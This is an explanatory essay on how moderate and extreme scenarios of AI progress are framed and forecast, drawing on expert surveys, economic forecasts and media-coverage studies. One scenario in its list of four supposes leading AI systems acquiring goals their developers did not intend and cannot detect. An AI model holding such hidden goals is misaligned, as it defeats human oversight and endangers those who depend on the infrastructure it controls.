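# Moderate and extreme scenarios of AI progress: how framing shapes public and policymaker attention

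## What makes a scenario of AI progress moderate or extreme

A scenario of AI progress describes how artificial intelligence may develop over a period of years and how that would affect jobs, security, government and daily life. In some scenarios, AI keeps improving and disrupts particular industries, much as earlier technologies did. In others, AI systems surpass people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years, and human extinction or vast abundance follows. Companies, academics, campaigners and governments all write scenarios, and the futures they choose to describe may affect what the public worries about and what legislators and officials spend their time on. Finding out whether they do requires clear definitions as well as evidence, because people use "extreme" and "attention" in several senses and often switch between them.

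### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it does not need to include a probability. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. It warns that these are not predictions and does not assess how likely each one is. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or what value a quantity will take. "There is a 20% chance that American unemployment passes 10% by 2028" is a forecast.

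A conditional forecast assumes that a given scenario comes true. When *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to assume rapid AI progress, the experts expected the American economy to grow by around 4% a year. That figure doesn't show how likely they thought rapid progress was. A forecaster can calculate the overall probability of an outcome by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the probability of the outcome within it, then adding the results. In a made-up example, if rapid progress has a 20% chance, and mass unemployment has a 50% chance under rapid progress and a 5% chance otherwise, the overall chance of mass unemployment is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. A journalist who reported the 50% without saying that it assumes rapid progress would overstate the risk more than threefold.

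If the writer of a scenario gives no probability, readers may supply one. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. It describes American unemployment of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 share index after AI has replaced large numbers of white-collar workers. The essay opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction". Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), published the next day, was headlined "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028".

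That Monday the Dow Jones share index lost over 800 points. The market columnist DePorre (2026) named the essay as the primary reason, although he noted its disclaimer. Bloomberg, in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), wrote more cautiously that a work of fiction may have "partly caused" the dip. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite reminders that it was drama. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied to the essay with current economic data, as one would normally answer a forecast (Fortune, 2026).

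The headline is clearly a misreading, but the share prices are harder to interpret. DePorre was judging the cause on the same day, in a market already nervous about AI, and investors could have sold without mistaking the essay for a prediction. An investor whose estimate of the chance of such a collapse rose from 1% to 3% after reading the essay would have had a sound reason to hold fewer shares, while still thinking the story very unlikely.

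Some writers blur the line between a scenario and a forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) called their month-by-month story of superhuman AI a scenario, but gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, while their median years (by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Any detailed story also calls for caution, because each event a writer adds can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

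### Pace, severity and improbability

"Extreme" can describe a scenario's pace (how fast AI capabilities grow), its severity (how good or bad the result is for people), or its improbability.

Discussions of the pace of AI progress usually refer to two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at human level or better across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all of them. Neither threshold is sharp, and the Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before reaching it. In a rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks by a stated date, usually 2030. In a moderate-progress scenario, AI keeps improving and changes much work, but does not pass that point by the date.

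Neither label settles how things turn out. Four cases make this plain:

- *Rapid and benign.* AI outperforms experts by 2030, stays under human control, and the gains in medicine and income spread widely.
- *Rapid and catastrophic.* AI reaches the same level, but the leading systems have acquired goals that their developers did not intend and cannot detect, and people have already handed them control of critical infrastructure.
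- *Moderate and benign.* Progress slows, job losses stay within a few occupations, and defenders mostly keep up with criminals who use AI.
- *Moderate yet catastrophic.* No system ever surpasses people in general, but harms pile up. Attacks on hospitals and power grids become routine, forged video wears away trust in elections, and officials hand decisions to systems that nobody supervises. A country could survive any one of these. The catastrophe comes when damage arrives faster than institutions can repair it.

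Published scenarios support most of this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", which follow from roughly the same premises. Two of the slower British scenarios share the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but one scores 4 for security and the other 2. The moderate but catastrophic case has the least support. The Government Office for Science accepts that AI could do "significant harm" without dramatic gains in capability, and that people could lose control gradually by outsourcing their decisions. But significant harm is less than catastrophe, and whether it could add up to one depends on how well societies recover between shocks, on which the history of AI so far offers little evidence.

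When Karger and colleagues analyzed economists' forecasts, they found that the experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Two people can therefore agree on the pace of progress and still expect very different results. This finding covers growth and employment, not extinction. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats the pace of progress (fast or gradual) and the concentration of AI development as separate variables in its scenarios.

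A reader can find a scenario's pace and severity in the text, but its probability depends on a person's beliefs given the evidence, so it can change from year to year while the text stays the same. When the British government's foresight team set the two ends of each scale for its earlier scenarios, it looked for outcomes that were "plausible but extreme", which would be a contradiction if extreme meant improbable. A moderate scenario can also be improbable. One in which every trend continues smoothly to 2030, with no surprise in technology, markets or politics, may be less dramatic than the alternatives but no more likely.

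The confusion matters in arguments about policy. An official who dismisses a scenario as "too extreme to plan for" may mean that it is unlikely, which forecasters can dispute. If the official means only that the outcome would be terrible, that is normally a reason to plan for it.

### The moving baseline

What counts as moderate also depends on the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. However, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably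 measure anything above 16 hours. These results are for software tasks at a success rate of about half, and they do not show that models can work as autonomously in other fields.

The British scenarios show the same shift. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the Government Office for Science first drafted in 2023, used a capability scale that ran from systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight to "Initial AGI". In the 2026 edition, even the lowest score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and AI writes nearly all code in the slowest scenario. The office also rewrote a 2023 scenario that had a middling capability score of 3 and gave the new version a 1 to mark it as a slowdown.

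In 2023, a reader who imagined moderate AI progress was probably picturing a better chatbot, while a reader in 2026 may be picturing software that works alone for days. Anyone who compares surveys or experiments from the two years needs to check the text that respondents read, since "moderate" could refer to very different scenarios.

### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out over others. Druckman (2001) complained that the many fields that rely on the terms "frame" and "framing" do not define them precisely or consistently. The most useful distinction for AI scenarios is between equivalence framing and emphasis framing.

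In equivalence framing, a speaker puts the same facts in different words. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives an example from poverty reporting, in which a politician can say that 100 families lose their homes every day or give the total for the year (36,500, though the text prints 3,650). Similarly, an AI researcher who believes there is a 5% chance of human extinction can speak of a 95% chance of survival. Anyone who accepts one statement must accept the other, so if audiences respond differently, the wording is the cause.

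In emphasis framing, a speaker chooses which aspects of an issue to present. One briefing on AI may cover job losses and fraud while another covers loss of control, and both may be accurate. The choice between a moderate and an extreme scenario is nearly always a choice of emphasis, which makes its effects harder to interpret. If people who read about extinction become more worried than people who read about unemployment, the frame may have brought forward a fear they already had. They may also have learned of a new danger, in which case they are responding to information and not just to its presentation. An experimenter can partly separate these explanations, for instance by measuring what participants knew beforehand or by giving both groups the same facts in different proportions, but not by simply comparing responses to two texts.

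Most real messages about AI progress differ in several ways at once. A text on rapid progress ending in extinction differs from a text on moderate progress with job losses in pace, in severity and usually in how likely readers think the scenario is. If the first text alarms people more, the comparison does not show which difference is the cause. To find out, an experimenter would also need to test other combinations, such as rapid progress with a good outcome.

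### Attention and salience

Attention is not one quantity either. Researchers and pollsters measure several things under that name:

| Form of attention | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the matter | A survey question on how much people have heard |
| Concern | How much it worries someone | A rating scale |
| Salience | How high it ranks among matters people think important | A ranking, or an open question about the country's most important problem |
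| Information-seeking | Effort to learn more | Web searches, requests for a briefing |
| Clicks | Opening an article, email or advertisement | Website and email records |
| Agenda time | Time that an institution gives to the matter | Hearings, debates, meetings |

Salience differs from concern because it is a ranking. If someone's worry about AI rises from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale while their worry about rent rises from 7 to 9, their concern about AI has increased but its salience has not. A pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" has already brought AI to mind, whereas an open question about the country's most important problem leaves respondents to think of it themselves. Many people who express worry in answer to the first question would never mention AI in answer to the second. Salience also differs from belief, because a person can think that AI has a one in ten chance of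 ending in disaster and still care more about hospital waiting times.

People's behaviour creates further gaps between measures of attention. A reader may click on a strange headline out of curiosity and close the page after two sentences. Once nearly everyone has heard of AI, more coverage can change only what they think or how much they care. Agenda time is limited too. A committee chair has a fixed number of hearing days and other issues to cover, so public worry about AI may rise for a year without leading to a single hearing. Officials also sometimes spend months on a technical standard that few voters know exists.

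Communication researchers draw a related distinction between framing and agenda-setting, the power of news media to influence which topics people consider important. The blogger alelazic, in *Notes on frames and framing effects* (2021), quotes Druckman's version of the difference, in which framing studies vary how someone describes an issue and agenda-setting studies vary how much emphasis the issue receives. A newspaper that doubled its number of AI stories without altering their content would change the emphasis. If it ran the same number of stories but moved from job losses to extinction, it would change the description. Extreme scenarios could do both, by giving editors a reason to run more stories on AI and by changing what those stories are about, so counting headlines is not enough to separate the two effects.

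## How likely forecasters think each scenario is

Whether extreme scenarios take up too much attention depends partly on how likely they are. Nobody can measure the probability of a future that will happen only once, so the closest thing to evidence is informed people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, has done the most detailed recent work on AI scenarios. Its respondents gave a middle path a probability of roughly 50%, and usually gave rapid progress between 10% and 25%. The meaning of these estimates depends a good deal on how the institute asked for them.

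### The panel and its three scenarios

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

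The panel considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. Karger and colleagues, who used the same three scenarios in their survey of economists, summarize them along these lines:

- *Slow.* AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
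- *Moderate.* AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- *Rapid.* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

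In the first results, the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The slow and moderate scenarios, in which AI does not surpass people at most tasks by 2030, therefore received about three quarters of the probability. By contrast, leaders of the main AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

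The panel's survey of February 2026 produced similar figures. These are medians, so the rows need not add up to 100%:

| Group (LEAP, February 2026) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| General public | 28% | 49% | 20% |

The public's and experts' forecasts look almost identical here, but they were much further apart on specific questions in 2025. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected slower progress on most outcomes. The surveys were months apart, which may explain some of the contrast. People with no settled view may also give a vivid scenario a round number like 20%, whatever they expect of AI in particular cases.

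Averages also hide wide disagreement within each group. For example, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP experts thought that most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while the least optimistic quarter put the share below 10%.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but they had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Yarrow (2025) pointed out in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, that these are different quantities. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 80% or 90% likely to win the election.

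The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability they give that scenario. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will surpass people so plainly that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% will. She should expect an average share of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%. Ben is certain that AI in 2030 will be very good at some things and poor at others, and that 23% of the panel will call this rapid progress. He also answers 23%, although he sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. Carla agrees with Anna about everything but reports the most likely result instead of the average, so she answers 5%.

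Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, defended the method under Yarrow's post. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so the institute uses the panel's own later judgement as the answer, which lets it score forecasters and reward the accurate ones. Murphy also argued that the institute could present the results as probabilities if it added that they referred to the "best matching" scenario. By early December 2025, after another forum member had taken up the argument, the institute changed its report. In the revised sentence, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

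One of the panel's forecasters admitted in the discussion to having misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. This is only one person, but it suggests that the published average may mix answers to different questions. The 23% figure is close to a probability if most respondents reasoned as Anna did, which is what people assume when they quote it to show that experts give rapid progress a one in four chance.

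### Three options and no "none of these"

Yarrow also objected to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to divide their answers among three futures, and even the slowest contained a lot of progress. In that scenario's full text, AI resolves most customer complaints for companies that use it, makes three-minute songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and plans and books a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Yarrow considered this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and thought the lowest option should have had AI more or less stagnate. As evidence, Yarrow noted that users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect household robots comparable to the scenario's until mid-2032.

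Forecasters' answers may be anchored, meaning that their estimates drift towards the values a question presents. If a respondent expects stagnation but the slowest scenario on the form involves a capable digital assistant, they may conclude that informed people have ruled out stagnation, and assign more probability to faster progress. This framing effect works on experts through the choice of scenarios and their labels.

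Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, disagreed in the comments. He argued that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that most of the abilities listed in that scenario seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025. He also found the answers reassuring, because respondents who saw the slow scenario as a high bar would have given it more than 28%. Yarrow replied that nobody can detect a framing effect from one version of a question, just as nobody can judge a drug from only the patients who took it. If the panel had put 95% on the slow scenario, someone could have claimed that the experts had seen through the framing.

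Yarrow is right about the logic, and other surveys show that the effects can be enormous. In 2023, the institute found that respondents asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those asked for a "1 in X" chance, and shown examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In a survey of AI researchers the same year, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people was 2047 when the question referred to automating all "tasks" and 2116 when it referred to all "occupations".

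These cases show that a second version of a question needs testing even when experts answer it and it is carefully worded. Murphy said that LEAP was running such tests and would publish them. The cases don't show that the LEAP answers are off by a similar amount. Murphy regarded the extinction result as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, and noted that people can reasonably distinguish between tasks and occupations. A probability near 50% also leaves less room for error than one near zero.

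His main reply was that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that he would not use it to inform his own views about them. By "extreme" he meant anything above or below the question's scale, including stagnation. He thought the middle of the range was "interesting" and underexplored, and wanted LEAP to explore it. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and other questions in LEAP cover a wider range. His team had tried a version that first described current AI, but additions like that also lengthen the survey.

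He also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, while others read the same paragraph as describing near-AGI. Murphy and colleagues had summarized the scenario as progress stalling "at close-to-current levels". Developments in software have favoured the present-day reading. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete had reached 12 hours by February 2026, although its test tasks are not freelance jobs.

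### What economists expect to follow

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147 finished it, and the researchers then removed those who did not meet their criteria. Only two of the economists came from the sample of prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, but this cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those willing to complete such a long survey about it.

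The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Economists on LEAP gave it a median of 20% in February 2026, twice the economists' median in this survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that opinion may have shifted over the winter, although the two surveys had different participants.

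They then asked what would happen to the economy, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario came true. The answers below are medians. Growth is the annual average over five years, and labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth 2025–29: overall / if rapid | Growth 2045–49: overall / if rapid | Participation in 2050: overall / if rapid |
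|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58% / 55% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58% / 55% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60% / 58% |

The growth of "around 4%" in Karger and colleagues' abstract matches the median for 2045–49 when economists and AI experts are pooled, not the economists' own forecast. American growth averaged about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025 and about 4% during the postwar boom of 1951 to 1973, so even the growth that economists expect in a world of superhuman AI has a precedent. No group predicted anything near the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

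In their written explanations, the economists most often pointed to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity. The economists also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. American labour force participation was 62.6% in January 2025 and would fall even without AI as the population ages. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, and estimate that rapid progress would take about 10 million more people out of the labour force by 2050 than slow progress would.

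The economists' overall forecast is also roughly what their scenario forecasts imply. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. If economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely (28%), and the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, the result would rise only to 2.6%.

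Karger and colleagues reached a similar result more formally by splitting the total variation in the growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

- About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- About 16% came from economists disagreeing with each other about growth within a given scenario.
- About 5% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
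- About 0.3% came from economists disagreeing about how likely the scenarios were.

Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in a 2025 review of growth forecasts, saying that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. The two positions may be partly compatible, because two economists who both assume the "rapid" scenario can still imagine different AI capabilities, and the analysis would then record their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations showed that respondents read the scenarios fairly consistently. They also concede that their sample and scenarios may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress. The result therefore describes disagreement among these economists and does not establish why economists disagree with the heads of AI companies.

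Economists and members of the public said which policies they supported without assuming any scenario. Economists most often supported retraining for displaced workers (72%), followed by more generous unemployment insurance (62%) and a large federal programme to speed up AI research (56%). Only 37% of them supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, compared with 48% and 57% of the public. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the economy, so differences in their forecasts cannot explain much of the fourfold gap in support for the job guarantee. Beliefs about the proper role of government probably matter more, so changing the scenarios people hear about may not be enough to change the policies they want.

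### The panel's later forecasts and its record

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports LEAP's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although medians taken across a group don't multiply exactly.

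A median of 2050 can be consistent with a 20% weight on rapid progress by 2030, because AI could surpass people at most tasks and still fall short of the best professionals in some occupations for years. The median depends heavily on the word "every" in the definition, which a headline that reports only the year leaves out.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the panel has substantially underestimated progress. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for testing AI, and 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The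 last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Between the forecasts and that result, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of all its problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable with the forecasts.

The forecasters' misses on benchmarks are a reason to shift some probability from the slow scenario to the faster ones, though it is hard to say how much. Benchmarks contain well-defined problems with checkable answers, on which AI has improved fastest, while the scenarios also depend on whether AI can write good novels and run useful robots. The misses also don't show that the economists are wrong about growth. Their growth forecasts rest mostly on how slowly firms and institutions adopt new technology, and nobody can yet check a forecast of growth under rapid progress.

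### How much the middle figures can carry

The surveys support the claim that informed people take moderate progress seriously. Across surveys with different samples, nearly every group gave the middle scenario close to half the probability, and no group's average for rapid progress exceeded a quarter. The three-option format could explain some of this, because the middle option is an obvious place for an unsure respondent to put 50%. A version with five scenarios, two of them slower than the current "slow", would show how much of the probability stays in the middle.

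The surveys are much weaker evidence about how badly things could go. The three scenarios describe only the pace of progress, so a respondent who expects rapid progress to cure cancer and one who expects it to end in disaster would give the same answer. The economic questions provide some information about severity, but the lowest percentile Karger and colleagues asked for was the 10th, the value that a respondent thinks the outcome has a one in ten chance of falling below. Someone who gave human extinction a 5% chance could therefore enter nearly the same numbers as someone who thought it impossible.

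When respondents gave a range, it was wide. The economists' combined forecasts gave about a one in seven chance that, under rapid progress, labour-force participation would be below 45% in 2050, a level that would mean tens of millions of Americans had left the workforce. Their median forecast of 55% does not show this risk. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical charts displayed beside each question may have pulled answers towards past experience, which would make moderate outcomes look more likely than respondents believed.

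## Whether and why public discussion concentrates on extreme outcomes

Researchers who have counted news articles about AI mostly find that extinction and superintelligence do not crowd out other topics, although critics often complain that they do. In a sample of over 16,000 articles about AI harms, about one in fourteen mentioned an existential threat, while half dealt with harms to work, politics and society. Alarming outcomes were more prominent in headlines during the first months of 2023, when the complaint became common.

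### What journalists publish about AI

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles that reported harms and sorted those harms into categories. An article could report several kinds of harm, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The study leaves out six other categories because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognizing them.

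| Category of harm | Examples from the coverage | Share of harm-reporting articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
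| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Economic harms alone appeared in about 25% of the articles that reported any harm, more than three times the share that mentioned existential harms. The other 62% of the collection reported no harm, so articles that mentioned an existential threat made up less than 3% of the total.

In a check against 1,060 harms that the researchers had labelled themselves, the model put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. But even if it missed half of the articles about existential harms, such articles would still make up less than 15% of the coverage that reported harms. A more serious limitation is that most of the articles the researchers tried to download were behind paywalls or no longer online. If newspapers with paywalls publish more essays about superintelligence than free websites do, the sample understates how much politicians and executives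 read about it.

Existential threats appeared in 9.1% of articles reporting AI harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those in left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries, examines American outlets more closely. Both sides reported on AI safety failures, but left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction.

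Headlines give more support to the critics. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (2023), Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. The most common theme was "impending danger", at 37%, followed by explanations of the technology at 26%. Headlines about AI's benefits made up 13%. The danger theme was nearly as common in The Times (47%) as in the tabloid Daily Star (50%). This theme included a headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk as well as one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", so at most 37% of the headlines were about extinction.

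General references to danger have also become more common. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles that mentioned danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. More of these mentions were of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further detail, which readers could take to mean anything from a biased hiring tool to human extinction.

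Promises of abundance are harder to count because these studies measure positive coverage in general. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 55% of coverage from March to October 2020 presented AI as a tool of social progress, while 33% presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology with catastrophic or uncontrollable effects. Its example of social progress is a television story about doctors using AI against the coronavirus, a far more modest benefit than an end to scarcity. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

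The most prestigious American newspapers were more restrained. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. The articles were mostly cautious in tone and focused more on current uses than on speculative futures. They were more positive only when developers or vendors were talking about their own products. The articles predate ChatGPT, and studies of the period since then disagree on whether positive coverage still dominates.

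Extinction could take up far more of the conversation on Twitter than in newspapers, and studies of news coverage would not detect it. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down as one of the main debates, but they were building a theory of how people make sense of AI and did not set out to test whether extreme outcomes dominate.

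News coverage of AI is mostly about business and immediate harms, not extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes may still dominate the stories that people remember and those that reach heads of government.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as a sign of the fears that followed ChatGPT's release, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that new AI tools threatened the survival of human civilization.

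The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised a wider range of concerns than its reputation suggests. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, but also whether they should let machines spread propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of their earlier paper on the dangers of language models replied that the letter drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing. The leading laboratories did not pause. News outlets soon reported that Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, was planning his own AI system.

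On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) judges that no similar effort has attracted more attention from the public and the media.

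The statement contained no probability, date or policy, so researchers could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. This made it easier to get famous people to sign, but readers could not tell how worried the signatories were or what they wanted governments to do.

These documents don't account for the whole wave of alarm in 2023. Roe and Perkins counted 38 British headlines about AI in January, 133 in February and 127 in March, so the biggest jump came before the letter, in the month when Microsoft and Google both announced chatbots. Roe and Perkins also stopped collecting headlines on the day the extinction statement appeared, so it can explain almost none of their 37%.

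*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, referred to "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. Superintelligence also came up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. O'Shaughnessy argued that this talk had begun to shape policy, because the British government was organizing its global AI summit around "safety" rather than privacy, jobs or human rights. He may be right, but officials had also been using ChatGPT and GPT-4 for months, which could have alarmed them even if they had read no open letters.

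### Memory, dread and probability

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in 1973. Because of it, a widely reported plane crash can make flying seem more dangerous. There is no real AI catastrophe to remember, but many people remember HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Brewer and colleagues point out that news stories about AI often refer to such films.

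Availability bias should favour immediate harms at least as much as extreme outcomes, because immediate harms have real victims. News reports linked the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, to his conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that his story leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. The same bias could lead critics of the media to conclude that extinction dominates the news, if they remember a front page about it and forget twenty articles about new products.

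Dread is a separate mechanism. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two factors explained much of how risky a hazard seemed. Dread was high for hazards that people found uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. People wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely than the public's did.

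An AI system that escapes human control would presumably score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Online fraud is familiar and rarely fatal, so it inspires less dread even when it affects far more people. This would explain why people say they are worried when asked about AI catastrophe. It explains less about where they direct their attention, because Slovic measured how risky hazards seemed, and people can dread something without reading about it.

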